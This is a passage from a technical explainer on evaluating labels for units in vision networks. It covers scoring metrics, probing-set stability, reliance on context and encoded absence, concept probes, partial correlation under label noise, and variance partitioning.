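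Oikarinen and colleagues tried 18 scores on units from vision and language models, and on simulated units that matched a label perfectly. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in every version of both tests. For some of the scores, the table gives the percentage of real units for which the score fell. They treat the label as a prediction of the activation, so they use "precision" and "recall" the other way round from the definitions above, which the table follows.

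| Score | Labels removed | Labels added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | fail |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | fail |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | fail |
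| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fail |

Cosine similarity is correlation without first subtracting the averages, so it is sensitive to a unit's general level of activity. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, here measures how well the label ranks images that activate the unit above those that do not. Of the other eight scores, two gave mixed results and six failed.

Most failures happen because the unit or the attribute is rare. Accuracy, for example, is the same measure as coverage, so it has the same problem with rare attributes. When the unit and the attribute were both present in more than 10% of images, every score except precision passed the extra-labels test on simulated units.

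Random labels are an artificial kind of mistake, so the researchers also replaced them with real broader categories, and the results were nearly the same. They also checked whether each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for units whose function they already knew, mostly output units trained to recognise a given class. Correlation did best, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84, and IoU and F1, both at 0.81.

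The results weaken some of the evidence for particular labels. Balanced accuracy, the score used to support the airplane unit's label, often fails to distinguish a correct label from a narrower one, so "airplane" could score high even if it is too narrow. The 80% test that Dalal and colleagues used for web images measures only recall.

Web and computer-generated images cause a further difficulty, because the comparison images may contain the labelled thing without anyone having recorded it, like the skyscrapers in the test of the label "building". Scores that fail the missing-labels test work well here because they barely change when labels are missing, so researchers who use these images tend to choose them. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) measures average activation on generated images but acknowledges that this does not measure specificity, so it adds other scores, including correlation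 on real photographs.

### Judging a label by its top images

The most common check is to show people the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the label fits. This measures only precision. If the top 60 images for a unit are all photographs of kitchens and offices with tables, "table" fits every one, but so do "floor", "furniture" and "room". The many photographs that contain a floor but don't activate the unit rule out "floor", but this check doesn't show them to people.

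Adding some random images helps only partly. Some evaluations of language models use a sample in which half the inputs are among those that activate the unit most strongly and half are random. With this sample, correlation falls in the extra-labels test for only 60% of units, compared with 99.9% when all the inputs are sampled evenly.

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) worked out how to have people check labels across a whole collection of images. Marking every image for one unit and one label would cost about $600. They reduced this to $0.72 by showing workers 90 images per label, chosen mainly because they activated the unit unusually strongly or probably contained the labelled thing. They then corrected the calculation for this uneven selection.

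They used this to compare five labelling methods on 200 units from two networks trained on ImageNet. The best method's labels had an average correlation of 0.19 with the activations, and the other four averaged between 0.12 and 0.16. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in activity. Workers' mistakes, which affected about 13% of marks in a trial, may have lowered these figures, but even so most of the activity remained unexplained. The best method was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations instead of mainly the strongest.

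An automatic version of the test used a model to judge which images fitted each label. On one of the networks, Network Dissection's labels had an average correlation of 0.12 and the formulas from Mu and Andreas's method had 0.14. This improvement is much smaller than the 68% rise in IoU that Mu and Andreas reported, which suggests that longer formulas may add little outside a unit's strongest activity or the images used to find them. The comparison is not entirely fair, because this network had learned to recognise many animal species for which Broden has no labels.

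### How much depends on the probing set

Even a good score is only an estimate from the images at hand. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far it can be from the value that an unlimited supply of similar images would give. For accuracy, the error for every candidate label is at most

*r = √[ln(2C / δ) / 2n]*

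with probability 1 − *δ*, where *C* is the number of candidate labels and *n* is the number of images. With 150 labels, 1,000 photographs and *δ* = 0.05, *r* is about 0.066. The label with the highest measured score could then be worse than the truly best one by up to 2*r*, or 0.13.

For IoU, *n* counts only the images that activate the unit, have the attribute, or both. In the table example, *n* is 120 and *r* is about 0.19, so a measured IoU of 0.50 guarantees only that the true value lies between 0.31 and 0.69. Actual errors are usually smaller than this. Even a large probing set may be too small for a particular label, because 1,000 photographs contain little information about an attribute that appears in five of them. Halving *r* takes four times as many images.

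Yan and colleagues also measured how often a unit's label changes when the images change. They drew 100 new probing sets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and relabelled every unit with each set. Network Dissection gave a unit its most frequent label in an average of 79% of runs for one network, 91% for another and only 28% for a third, where the labels depended heavily on which images were used. For CLIP-Dissect, which matches units to words using a model trained on images and captions, the corresponding figures were 67%, 51% and 54%.

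A researcher can report a set of labels instead of one, starting with the most frequent label and adding the next most frequent until the set accounts for, say, 95 of the 100 runs. There is a proven lower limit on the probability that this set contains the right label if the right label is among the candidates and its true score exceeds every other candidate's by some margin.

### Attributes that always occur together

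The assumption about a margin fails when two attributes always occur together. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores, all calculated from the unit's activations and the record of which images have the attribute. If tables and chairs appear in exactly the same photographs, their records are identical, so the two labels tie on all 18 scores, as they did on the class-level correlations.

Outlines break this tie for tables and chairs, but not for attributes with the same outlines. Formulas can also tie. La Rosa and Gilpin give the example of "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" and "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which differ only for a ball pit in a dining room. No image in the collection has both labels, so the formulas have the same IoU, and the first formula's implication that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms is untested.

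Near-ties are almost as difficult. If the records for tables and chairs differ for only 2% of photographs, their accuracies can differ by at most 0.02. Even at that maximum, with 150 candidate labels, the formula above would require about 43,500 photographs to guarantee the right choice between tables and chairs.

Repeating the procedure on resampled images does not reveal the problem. If the original probing set has no table without a chair, none of the 100 new sets will have one either. A program that breaks ties alphabetically would then choose "chair" over "table" every time, so the label would appear perfectly stable.

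## Could the unit be responding to the setting, or to something absent?

Tables often appear with chairs, but they also appear in particular rooms, such as offices and kitchens. Unlike bathrooms, these rooms don't have bathtubs. A unit could respond to the room, or to the absence of a bathtub, and still look like a table detector.

Nothing in a scene classifier's training singles out the table. For each training photograph, a program compares the network's scores with the correct scene and adjusts every weight slightly to raise the correct scene's score. If a table, a row of cupboards and a ceiling light all help to identify a kitchen, training can strengthen a unit's response to all three. Zhou and colleagues expected objects to matter most, but they also listed textures and overall layout among the regularities a network could learn. When they stripped bedroom photographs down to the parts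 the network needed, a wall remained in 28% of them and a window in 21%. Most rooms have both, so they probably helped only in combination with other things.

### How much of the image a unit takes in

A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its activation at a given position. It grows from layer to layer. If a unit in the first layer covers 2 × 2 pixels, and a unit in the second layer covers 2 × 2 neighbouring positions in the first, the second unit depends on 3 × 3 pixels. After many layers, the receptive field can be larger than the image, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

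*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that a pixel's influence within that area roughly follows a bell curve, strongest at the centre, so the effective area is only a fraction of the theoretical one. Zhou and colleagues had earlier measured the effective area for units in their scene classifier. They covered an 11 × 11 pixel patch at about 5,000 positions in each photograph, recorded how much the unit's activation changed, and averaged the results over the photographs that activated the unit most. In the last convolutional stage, the receptive field was 195 pixels wide in theory but only about 72 in practice, or 14% of the area.

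This makes it less likely that such a unit depends on the whole room, but the measurement may understate the effect of context. Covering one small patch of a kitchen leaves the rest in view, so the activation may hardly change even if the unit depends on the kitchen. The researchers also lined up the photographs at the point of strongest activity before averaging, so a stove to the left of the table in one photograph and to the right in another would mostly disappear from the average. Units in the final layers, like those Dalal and colleagues labelled, can draw on the entire photograph.

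A small invented example shows how a unit can combine an object with its surroundings. Suppose a unit's activation at each position is

*max(0, 2 × table + 5 × room − 4)*,

where *table* is 1 if there is a table at that position, and *room* is 1 if the surroundings look like an office or kitchen.

| | Table | No table |
|---|---|---|
| Office or kitchen | 3 | 1 |
| Garden | 0 | 0 |

A unit that responds to the office setting can look like a table detector. The images that activate it most may all show tables, with the strongest activity over the table, so the label "table" could have a high IoU. Offices with tables may also activate it more than offices without them, so it passes the comparison within a class. But the unit still activates for an office with no table and stays inactive for a table in a garden. A researcher needs photographs of tables in other settings to discover this.

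### Activity in one place, cause in another

In vision transformers, a unit's activity over a table is even weaker evidence that the table caused it, because a transformer can combine information from distant patches in its early layers. A convolutional network combines neighbouring areas gradually.

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) examined this in a widely used transformer, studying features instead of single units. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the transformer's activations, which rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. For each feature, the researchers estimated how much each image patch contributed to its activation.

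One feature, which the researchers named "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor, but the contributions to its activity came from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. It was active only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face. Another appeared to detect open mouths but was active only when eyes and a nose were also present. The researchers looked through the first 100 features in each layer and judged the location of the activity to be misleading for about 14% in layer 22, the worst layer, and for very few before layer 9. These are one team's judgements by eye, but a more objective test supports them. When patches were added to a blank image, those with the largest estimated contributions generally restored a feature's activation faster than those where it had been most active.

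The same approach can also provide evidence that a unit is not responding to context. A follow-up, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), describes a feature that was active in scenes with armoured knights. The contributions came mainly from the metal of the armour, so the rest of the scene was probably not the cause.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme mismatch in DINOv2, a transformer trained on unlabelled images. For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three features that contributed most to recognising the class was active almost everywhere except on the animal. When the researchers masked the animal, the activity disappeared, so the feature depended on the animal being somewhere in the image. A map of its activity alone would instead suggest that it detects grass or some other background.

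Even when a researcher has found the right patch, it may have several properties at once. A patch of table may also be brown, flat and made of wood. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) notes that when features have similar patterns of activity, the patterns show where the relevant evidence is but not which aspect of it each feature encodes.

### Attributes inferred from their company

Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2018), in *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*, made an early attempt to detect reliance on context without any test images. They trained one convolutional network to score 40 attributes of celebrities' faces, such as "smiling" and "black hair", and another to score 24 attributes of scenes. Their method compares the relationships between attributes inside the network with the relationships that people would expect:

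1. For each training image, express the score for attribute *i* as a weighted sum of the activations in an early layer. Keep only the most useful activations, and call the list of weights *vᵢ*.
2. For each pair of attributes, calculate the cosine *(vᵢ · vⱼ) / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vⱼ‖)*. It is near 1 if the network infers both attributes from the same evidence, near 0 if it uses unrelated evidence, and near −1 if evidence for one counts against the other.
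3. Ask people which pairs should be related. Smiling, for example, should have nothing to do with black hair.
4. Compare the cosines for each pair with those expected for its type of relationship, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

If smiling people and black-haired people in the training photographs tended to have similar eyes or noses, the network might use those features for both attributes. The cosine between "smiling" and "black hair" would then be well above zero, and the method would flag the pair.

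The clearest example was "wearing lipstick". When the researchers covered the mouth in one photograph and pasted a different mouth into another, the lipstick score hardly changed, so the network was inferring lipstick from other parts of the face. Its error rate for lipstick was still only 8.1%, compared with an average of 11.1% for all the attributes. "Double chin", another of the four attributes with the largest divergences, had an error rate of only 4.5%. But few celebrities have a visible double chin, so a low error rate may have been easy to achieve, which makes lipstick the better evidence that a network can score an attribute accurately while relying on the wrong part of the image.

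In scenes, the network failed to learn that "man-made" and "foliage" should count against each other. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the many training photographs that contained both man-made things and vegetation.

They then tested whether the flagged pairs predicted mistakes. When the network wrongly treated two attributes as related, they looked at images with the rarer of the combinations that broke this relationship. For comparison, they chose combinations using only how often the attributes occurred together in the training labels.

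| Combinations chosen by | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on the chosen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, network's weights (top 5) | 73.8% | 40.2% |
| Faces, counts (top 5) | 74.1% | 60.4% |
| Scenes, network's weights (top 40) | 68.7% | 39.0% |
| Scenes, counts (top 40) | 63.4% | 35.9% |

Guessing would be right half the time on average, so an accuracy of about 40% suggests that the absence or presence of the attributes that usually accompany an attribute led the network to the wrong answer. For faces, examining the network's weights found these cases much better than counting labels did. For scenes, accuracy fell by nearly the same amount with both methods, at 29.7 and 27.5 percentage points. A researcher could therefore learn a good deal about where a scene classifier is likely to fail just by counting which attributes occur together.

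Counting is less informative about how strongly a network will rely on context. Zhang and colleagues trained 70 more networks after removing some or all of the training images in which two chosen attributes disagreed. A slight imbalance between "heavy makeup" and "pointy nose" produced a large divergence, while an imbalance between "male" and "oval face" hardly affected the network. By analogy, a strong association between tables and kitchens does not show that a particular network infers one from the other.

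The method is conservative because the researchers calculated what to expect for unrelated attributes by averaging over all the pairs that people had marked as unrelated. This assumes that the network had learned most of those pairs properly. The method can therefore find pairs that are worse than usual, but if the network inferred most attributes from context, that would look normal.

### Probes trained without the object

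In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) asked how well one could detect an object using only the things that resemble or accompany it. They worked with concept probes, which are simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of a layer's activations to predict whether, say, a horse is present. The weights define a direction across many units, and researchers often take a probe's high accuracy as proof that the direction represents horses.

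The team trained two probes for each of 148 kinds of object, using activations from a network trained on ImageNet:

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 photographs with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on more photographs without horses until it has wrongly classified 50 of them as containing one.
3. Train a second probe to distinguish these 50 false positives from the 50 horse-free photographs in the first step.
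4. Test both probes on new photographs with and without horses.

The second probe never trains on a photograph labelled as containing a horse, yet probes of this kind were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two directions for the same object were also similar, with an average cosine of 0.62. For comparison, the cosine between the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often share a room, was 0.44.

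Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues concluded that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations, meaning features that predict the object but are not necessary for it. Their result does not show whether the probe responds to the object's usual setting or to things that look like the object. A false positive for "horse" might show an empty pasture or a cow, and a probe that had learned the shape of cows would recognise many horses too. The high cosine is also partly a product of the procedure, because the false positives are the horse-free photographs that the ordinary probe classified as horses. They therefore differ from other horse-free photographs in exactly the ways that this probe responds to.

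In a more direct test, the researchers kept the object and replaced everything around it with a random image that did not contain that kind of object. They call accuracy on these images "hard accuracy". They also calculated a segmentation score, the share of the positive evidence for an object that comes from inside its outline. They tested ordinary probes, probes trained to match outlines of the object, and versions of each that had to use the same weights at every position in the image.

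| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary, same weights everywhere | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Trained on outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Trained on outlines, same weights everywhere | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

The ordinary probe was the second most accurate on normal photographs, but with new backgrounds it was barely better than guessing. Probes for "car" responded to roads and vegetation as well as cars. Some probes for "building" relied on the upper corners of the photograph, possibly to check for sky.

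The probes may not account for all of the fall in accuracy. An object could occupy as little as 1% of the photograph, so the new background may have changed most of the activations. The pasted images also look unlike anything in the training data. Even the probes trained on outlines reached only about 60% accuracy, so either the images were very hard or the network's activations had already mixed objects with their surroundings.

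The third measure, augmentation robustness, checks whether a probe's output stays the same when a change to the image leaves the object in place. If *v* is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and *Δz* is the change in the activations, the robustness for one image is

*1 − |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖*.

Ordinary probes scored 0.938 when the background changed and at least 0.978 when the researchers mirrored the image, removed its colour or added noise. These high scores are weak evidence that the probes ignore such changes, because with so many activations, a random direction would be almost perpendicular to any given change and would also score close to 1. The difference between the background score and the others is more informative, and again suggests that the probes depend on context.

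These results concern directions, but a single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. The problem with accuracy is therefore the same. If pastures predict horses, activity that follows pastures will also predict horses, whether it comes from one unit or a thousand. The percentages don't apply to single units, because an ordinary probe has far more weights than its 100 training photographs and can easily pick up accidental associations, whereas a researcher who labels a unit doesn't adjust its weights. On the other hand, the researchers at least trained their probes to find horses, while nobody trained the unit in the scene classifier to find tables.

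### Units activated by what is missing

One of the rival explanations for the class averages was that bathtubs suppress the unit. Suppose its activation is

*max(0, 6 − 1 × tiles − 4.5 × bathtub)*,

where *tiles* and *bathtub* are 1 if the photograph shows them and 0 if it does not. An office with neither gives 6.0, a kitchen with tiled walls gives 5.0, and a tiled bathroom with a bathtub gives 0.5. These are the class averages from the original example, and tables play no part in them.

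Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. By their definition, a unit encodes the absence of something in a given image if adding that thing would lower the unit's activation:

*f(image with it) < f(image without it)*.

The positive activation that the negative weights reduce can be a constant, like the 6 in the equation, so it doesn't have to come from walls or anything else in the image.

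People usually label a unit by looking at the images that activate it most, which hides this. For the unit in the equation, those images would contain no tiles or bathtubs. A person would see desks, tables and lamps, and name the unit after one of those. Methods that highlight the parts of an image responsible for an activation have the same limitation, because they can't highlight something that isn't there. Many units also turn negative totals into zero, so a bathtub that strongly suppresses the unit can look the same as an object that has no effect on it.

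Hesse and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to look for the images or patches that give the unit its lowest total before negative values become zero. The second is to find the parts of images from other classes that reduce the activation. For the unit in the example, a researcher would examine photographs of bathrooms and might find that the bathtub lowers the activation.

One demonstration of the problem used a tiny network trained to decide whether an image contained a green pixel. Every image also had between 8 and 12 irrelevant pixels that were red, blue or a mix of the two. Patches with red and blue pixels activated the "no green pixel" output most, so the standard method would label it a detector of red and blue. The patches that activated it least showed the green pixel, the feature the output actually depended on.

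In networks trained on ImageNet, the researchers took the 100 images that activated each unit most and pasted a patch of 48 × 48 pixels into a random corner. They then averaged the activations over all the units in the last layer before the classifier:

| Patch added | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

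The least activating patches had a significantly different effect from random ones for 2,036 of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50, all 512 in VGG19, and 615 of 768 in a vision transformer. The researchers also tested the formulas from Mu and Andreas's method, some of which contain a NOT. Patches showing the thing after the NOT reduced the activation no more than random patches did. So "NOT dining room" in such a formula means only that the unit's activity seldom overlaps with dining rooms, not that a dining room would suppress it.

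These figures show that almost any unit can be suppressed by something. This is unsurprising, since most units have some negative weights and the researchers picked the most suppressive patches from a large collection. The size of the effect is harder to judge because they averaged each unit's grid while it could still contain negative values. A very negative corner can therefore lower the average even if activity in the rest of the image stays the same, and later layers might receive a much smaller change.

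The network's answers give a better idea of how much suppression matters. For each correctly classified image, the researchers chose the unit that contributed most to the answer and pasted its eight least activating patches around the border. This changed the answer for 84% of the images, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch that suppresses one unit can also show another kind of animal and activate other units. When the researchers allowed the patches only to lower activations, the answer changed for 8.2% of images, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Suppression alone therefore had a modest effect, at least when they chose the patches for only one unit.

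In the individual units that Hesse and colleagues examined, suppression seemed to help distinguish similar classes. One unit important for recognising Border collies responded to features of that breed and was suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. They illustrated each unit with three patches selected from eight, and the full sets were more mixed, so "no Leonberger" would also be too simple a label.

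A network can rely on the absence of a feature even after researchers have trained it to ignore the feature's presence. In another experiment, every training photograph of a benign skin lesion contained a coloured sticker, and no photograph of a malignant lesion did. The team added a penalty to stop the network from using the sticker as evidence that a lesion was benign. The network still used the lack of a sticker as evidence of malignancy, and when the team put stickers on the malignant photographs instead of the benign ones, it recognised only 17% of the malignant lesions. Penalising both kinds of evidence raised this to 43%. It also raised average accuracy on photographs without stickers from 77% to 81%, the same as for a network trained on data without stickers.

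### When following the context is reasonable

Context is often good evidence, and a unit that ignored it could predict tables less well. Suppose a photograph shows only a straight wooden edge, partly hidden behind a person, and that such an edge is three times as likely to appear when there is a table as when there isn't. If 70% of kitchens have tables, the edge raises the odds of a table in a kitchen from 7:3 to 7:1, a probability of 88%. If 5% of bathrooms have them, the probability in a bathroom rises to just 14%. A unit whose activation tracked the probability of a table should therefore be much more active in the kitchen, although the edge looks the same in both rooms.

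The absence of a feature can be useful in the same way. Hesse and colleagues point out that a Border collie with a partly hidden snout is easier to recognise if nothing in the picture suggests a Leonberger. So we can't reject the label "table" just because a unit's activity changes with the setting. We also need to know whether, and by how much, the activity changes with the table when the setting stays the same.

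In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) accept that using context can make predictions more accurate but argue that it makes them poor explanations. Like Koh and colleagues, they studied classifiers that choose a class from attribute scores. If such a classifier scores "red fruit" by detecting a fruit bowl, the score doesn't show whether it detected any red fruit. They also found that attribute scores could depend on irrelevant parts of an image even when the training data contained no shortcut that would reward this. Explanations of a scene classifier can be circular in a similar way. If a unit thought to detect tables is active because the room looks like a kitchen, it adds little to say that the network recognised the kitchen by its table.

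The disagreement is partly about what the label is for. A unit that relies on context can still be used to check whether tables are present, as long as the new photographs resemble the old ones. But anyone who wants to explain the network's answer, or predict what it will do with a desk on a beach, needs to know about the context. There also isn't always a fact about which evidence is legitimate. Zhang and colleagues mention that a network might use rosy cheeks to infer lipstick, and they let the user decide whether that is a mistake.

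A more precise label can often resolve the ambiguity. The unit that was active for tables in offices and kitchens but not in gardens could be useful to the network, and "table in an office or kitchen" describes it better than "table" or "office or kitchen" alone. But any label that mentions tables would be wrong for the unit suppressed by tiles and bathtubs, however well its activity predicts tables.

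## Can existing images separate attributes that occur together?

Tables and chairs usually appear together, but most large collections have some photographs with only one of them. A researcher can use these photographs to find out which one a unit responds to, either by adjusting for chairs statistically or by picking out images that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the unit.

Suppose that a probing set has 1,000 photographs:

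| | Chair | No chair |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 450 | 50 |
| No table | 50 | 450 |

The correlation between chairs and tables is 0.8. Suppose also that the unit responds only to chairs. Its activation averages 5 for photographs with a chair and 1 for photographs without one, whether or not there is a table. Its activation also varies for other reasons, so its correlation with chairs is 0.7. Photographs with a table still activate it more than photographs without one, averaging 4.6 against 1.4, because 90% of them also have a chair. The correlation between tables and activation is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

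### Controlling for chairs

With only one attribute to control for, partial correlation has a simple formula. If *y* is the activation, *t* is the table label and *c* is the chair label, then

*r_yt·c = (r_yt − r_yc r_tc) / √[(1 − r_yc²)(1 − r_tc²)]*.

The adjustment gives the right answer. For tables, the numerator is 0.56 − 0.7 × 0.8, which is zero. For chairs, with tables as the control, the result is 0.252 / 0.497, or 0.51.

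Robinson's within-group correlation gives the same result if the researcher groups the photographs by whether they have a chair instead of by class.

The comparison loses precision because it needs photographs with only one of the two attributes, and there are just 100 of them. The variance inflation factor, *1 / (1 − r²)*, measures this loss. At a correlation of 0.8 the factor is 2.8, so the researcher needs 2.8 times as many photographs to estimate the effect of tables as precisely as if tables and chairs were unrelated. At 0.95 it is 10.3, and only 25 of the 1,000 photographs would have just one of the two. A factor of 10 is the usual warning sign, according to the University of Virginia Library's *Addressing Multicollinearity*, although some statisticians prefer 3 or even 2.

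With more than two attributes, *r²* is the share of the variation in one attribute that all the others predict together, as Penn State's *Detecting Multicollinearity Using Variance Inflation Factors* shows. Checking attributes in pairs can therefore miss the problem. If tables correlate at 0.6 with both chairs and lamps, and chairs and lamps are uncorrelated, the variance inflation factor for tables is 1.6 when checked against either one alone but 3.6 when checked against both.

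### Mistakes in the labels

Researchers often write that they controlled for something when they did not, according to *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research*. This can happen when labels are imperfect.

Suppose that the recorded chair labels correlate at 0.9 with the truth. In the example, that means annotators got 5% of them wrong. If the mistakes are random, the correlation of the recorded labels with the activation falls from 0.7 to 0.63, and their correlation with tables falls from 0.8 to 0.72. The partial correlation for tables is then

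*(0.56 − 0.63 × 0.72) / √[(1 − 0.63²)(1 − 0.72²)] = 0.106 / 0.539 = 0.20*.

The partial correlation for tables should be zero. It isn't, because some photographs marked as having no chair do have one, and these photographs tend to include a table and activate the unit. The partial correlation for recorded chairs is 0.39, so a researcher would probably conclude that the unit responds mainly to chairs and a little to tables. If annotators got 10% of the chair labels wrong and made no mistakes about tables, the two attributes would tie at 0.32. With more chair errors than that, tables would look like the better label. In the trial by Oikarinen and colleagues, crowd workers got about 13% of marks wrong.

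Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show the same effect with invented data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Both rise on hot days, and over 120 simulated days their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. Controlling instead for one person's rating of how hot the day felt reduced it only to 0.33, which was still statistically significant. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times and found a false association 92% of the time.

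Those ratings were much noisier than the chair labels. On Westfall and Yarkoni's scale, the ratings had a reliability of 0.40, while chair labels that correlate at 0.9 with the truth have a reliability of 0.81. Psychologists conventionally accept a reliability of about 0.8.

A larger probing set makes this problem worse because it makes the researcher more confident in a false result. The false partial correlation of 0.20 is about twice its standard error with 100 photographs and about six times with 1,000. Better labels help, and so does knowing how inaccurate the existing ones are. If careful relabelling of a small sample shows that the recorded chair labels correlate at 0.9 with the truth, dividing 0.63 and 0.72 by 0.9 recovers the original correlations, and the partial correlation for tables returns to zero. But this correction works only if the labelling mistakes are random, and annotators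 may be more likely to miss a chair when a table hides most of it.

Even perfect yes/no labels may not be enough to separate the attributes. If the unit responds to the number of chairs, a label that records only whether a chair is present omits that number. Among rooms with chairs, those with tables probably have more chairs, so tables would still predict the activation after adjustment for the chair label.

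### Choosing what to control for

A researcher can adjust only for attributes that someone has recorded. If the unit responds to ceiling lights and nobody labeled them, tables may still have a high partial correlation with the unit's activity after the researcher controls for every recorded attribute. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, which concerns predictions from brain scans, describes unidentified confounds as very hard to handle with statistical methods.

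The same article also warns that controlling for many confounds may remove the signal itself. If the confounds include "tabletop" or "table leg", controlling for them removes most of the variation in tables, and a real table detector could appear not to respond to tables. The researcher cannot determine from the data whether "tabletop" is a confound or part of what they mean by a table.

### Rival descriptions of the same brain areas

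Neuroscientists have had a similar problem with three areas of the human brain that respond more strongly to places than to objects. Some thought that these areas respond to simple patterns of light and dark, others to distance, and others to the kinds of objects in view. Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015), in *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, compared the three explanations on the same data. Four people viewed 1,386 photographs of natural scenes in a brain scanner, and the researchers described each photograph in three ways:

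- Fourier power: nine numbers for the amount of coarse and fine detail at different orientations.
- Subjective distance: one of five ranges for how far away the main content seemed, from under two feet to over 100.
- Object categories: 19 yes/no labels, such as furniture, sky and vehicle.

The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels. For each voxel, the researchers fitted regressions on 1,260 of the photographs to predict the response from each description, then tested them on the other 126. In the three scene areas, all three descriptions predicted the responses well.

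To find out whether the descriptions were predicting the same thing, the researchers used variance partitioning. For two descriptions, *A* and *B*, this takes three regressions: one with *A*, one with *B* and one with both. If *R²* is the share of the variance in the response that a regression explains, then

- unique to *A* = *R²_AB − R²_B*
- unique to *B* = *R²_AB − R²_A*
- shared = *R²_A + R²_B − R²_AB*.

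For the unit that responds to chairs, chairs alone explain 0.7² = 0.49 of the variance, tables alone explain 0.56² = 0.31, and both together explain 0.49. So 0.18 is unique to chairs, nothing is unique to tables, and 0.31 is shared. Nearly two-thirds of what chairs explain is shared with tables, although tables don't affect the unit. The shared part can therefore be large even when only one of the attributes affects the unit.

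In the scene areas, most of the variance that any of the three descriptions explained was explained by all three. Only object categories explained any variance that the other two did not, which resembles the result for chairs and tables. Lescroart and colleagues considered all three explanations plausible, although this result might suggest that the areas respond to objects and that the attributes in the other two descriptions merely accompany objects. They noted that the advantage of object categories varied between the four people.

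Noisy labels are another reason for caution. Five ranges are a crude measure of distance. If distance affects the responses, some of its effect could be wrongly attributed to the object labels, as happened with tables when annotators mislabelled the chairs.

The method did distinguish the descriptions in other brain areas. Only Fourier power explained unique variance in the primary visual cortex, which handles the early stages of vision, and only object categories did so in an area known for responding to faces.

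Checking that attributes are mostly uncorrelated doesn't avoid the problem, because the few that matter for a particular unit may still be correlated. The correlation between features from different descriptions averaged only 0.11 in absolute value, but the features that activated the scene areas most were more closely related. For example, "sky" correlated at 0.39 with the second-farthest range of distances. The researchers tested how much this mattered by simulating voxel responses to the same photographs. When they chose the simulated voxels' preferences largely at random, each description explained some variance that the others didn't. When they used the preferences measured in the scene areas, the descriptions again shared much of the variance. Similarly, someone deciding whether a unit detects tables or chairs may be unable to separate the two, even if most of the 150 attributes on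 their list are unrelated.

Lescroart and colleagues also checked the photographs from two earlier studies that argued for distance or related properties. In both sets, distance was correlated with Fourier power, so neither study could rule out Fourier power as the simpler explanation. They recommended building new sets of natural photographs in which the rival features are less correlated, perhaps by sampling from very large online collections. They advised against filtering the photographs or restricting their variety, because the results might then not hold for ordinary scenes.

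### Look-alike images that leave the unit quiet

A researcher can apply this idea to one unit at a time by looking for pairs of similar images that activate it very differently. If a unit is active for one image of a dining room and inactive for another that looks much the same, the differences between the images are clues to what the unit detects.

*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced FALCON, a method for using existing images to separate attributes that occur together. FALCON takes the images that activate a unit most and crops each to the region responsible. It then searches a collection of about 400 million captions for five that fit each crop, and scores the words in them. The search uses CLIP, a model that converts images and text into lists of numbers that are similar when the text fits the image. Finally,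 FALCON looks for images that activate the unit less than average but affect the network's other units much as the first images did, and discards any word that also describes these new images.

In one example, the activating images showed komondors, a breed of dog with a white, corded coat. The best-scoring words were "white" (0.37) and "dog" (0.30), followed by "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". The look-alikes included other white dogs, so FALCON dropped "white" and "dog" and kept the other four words. Keeping only the best-scoring word would have left "white".

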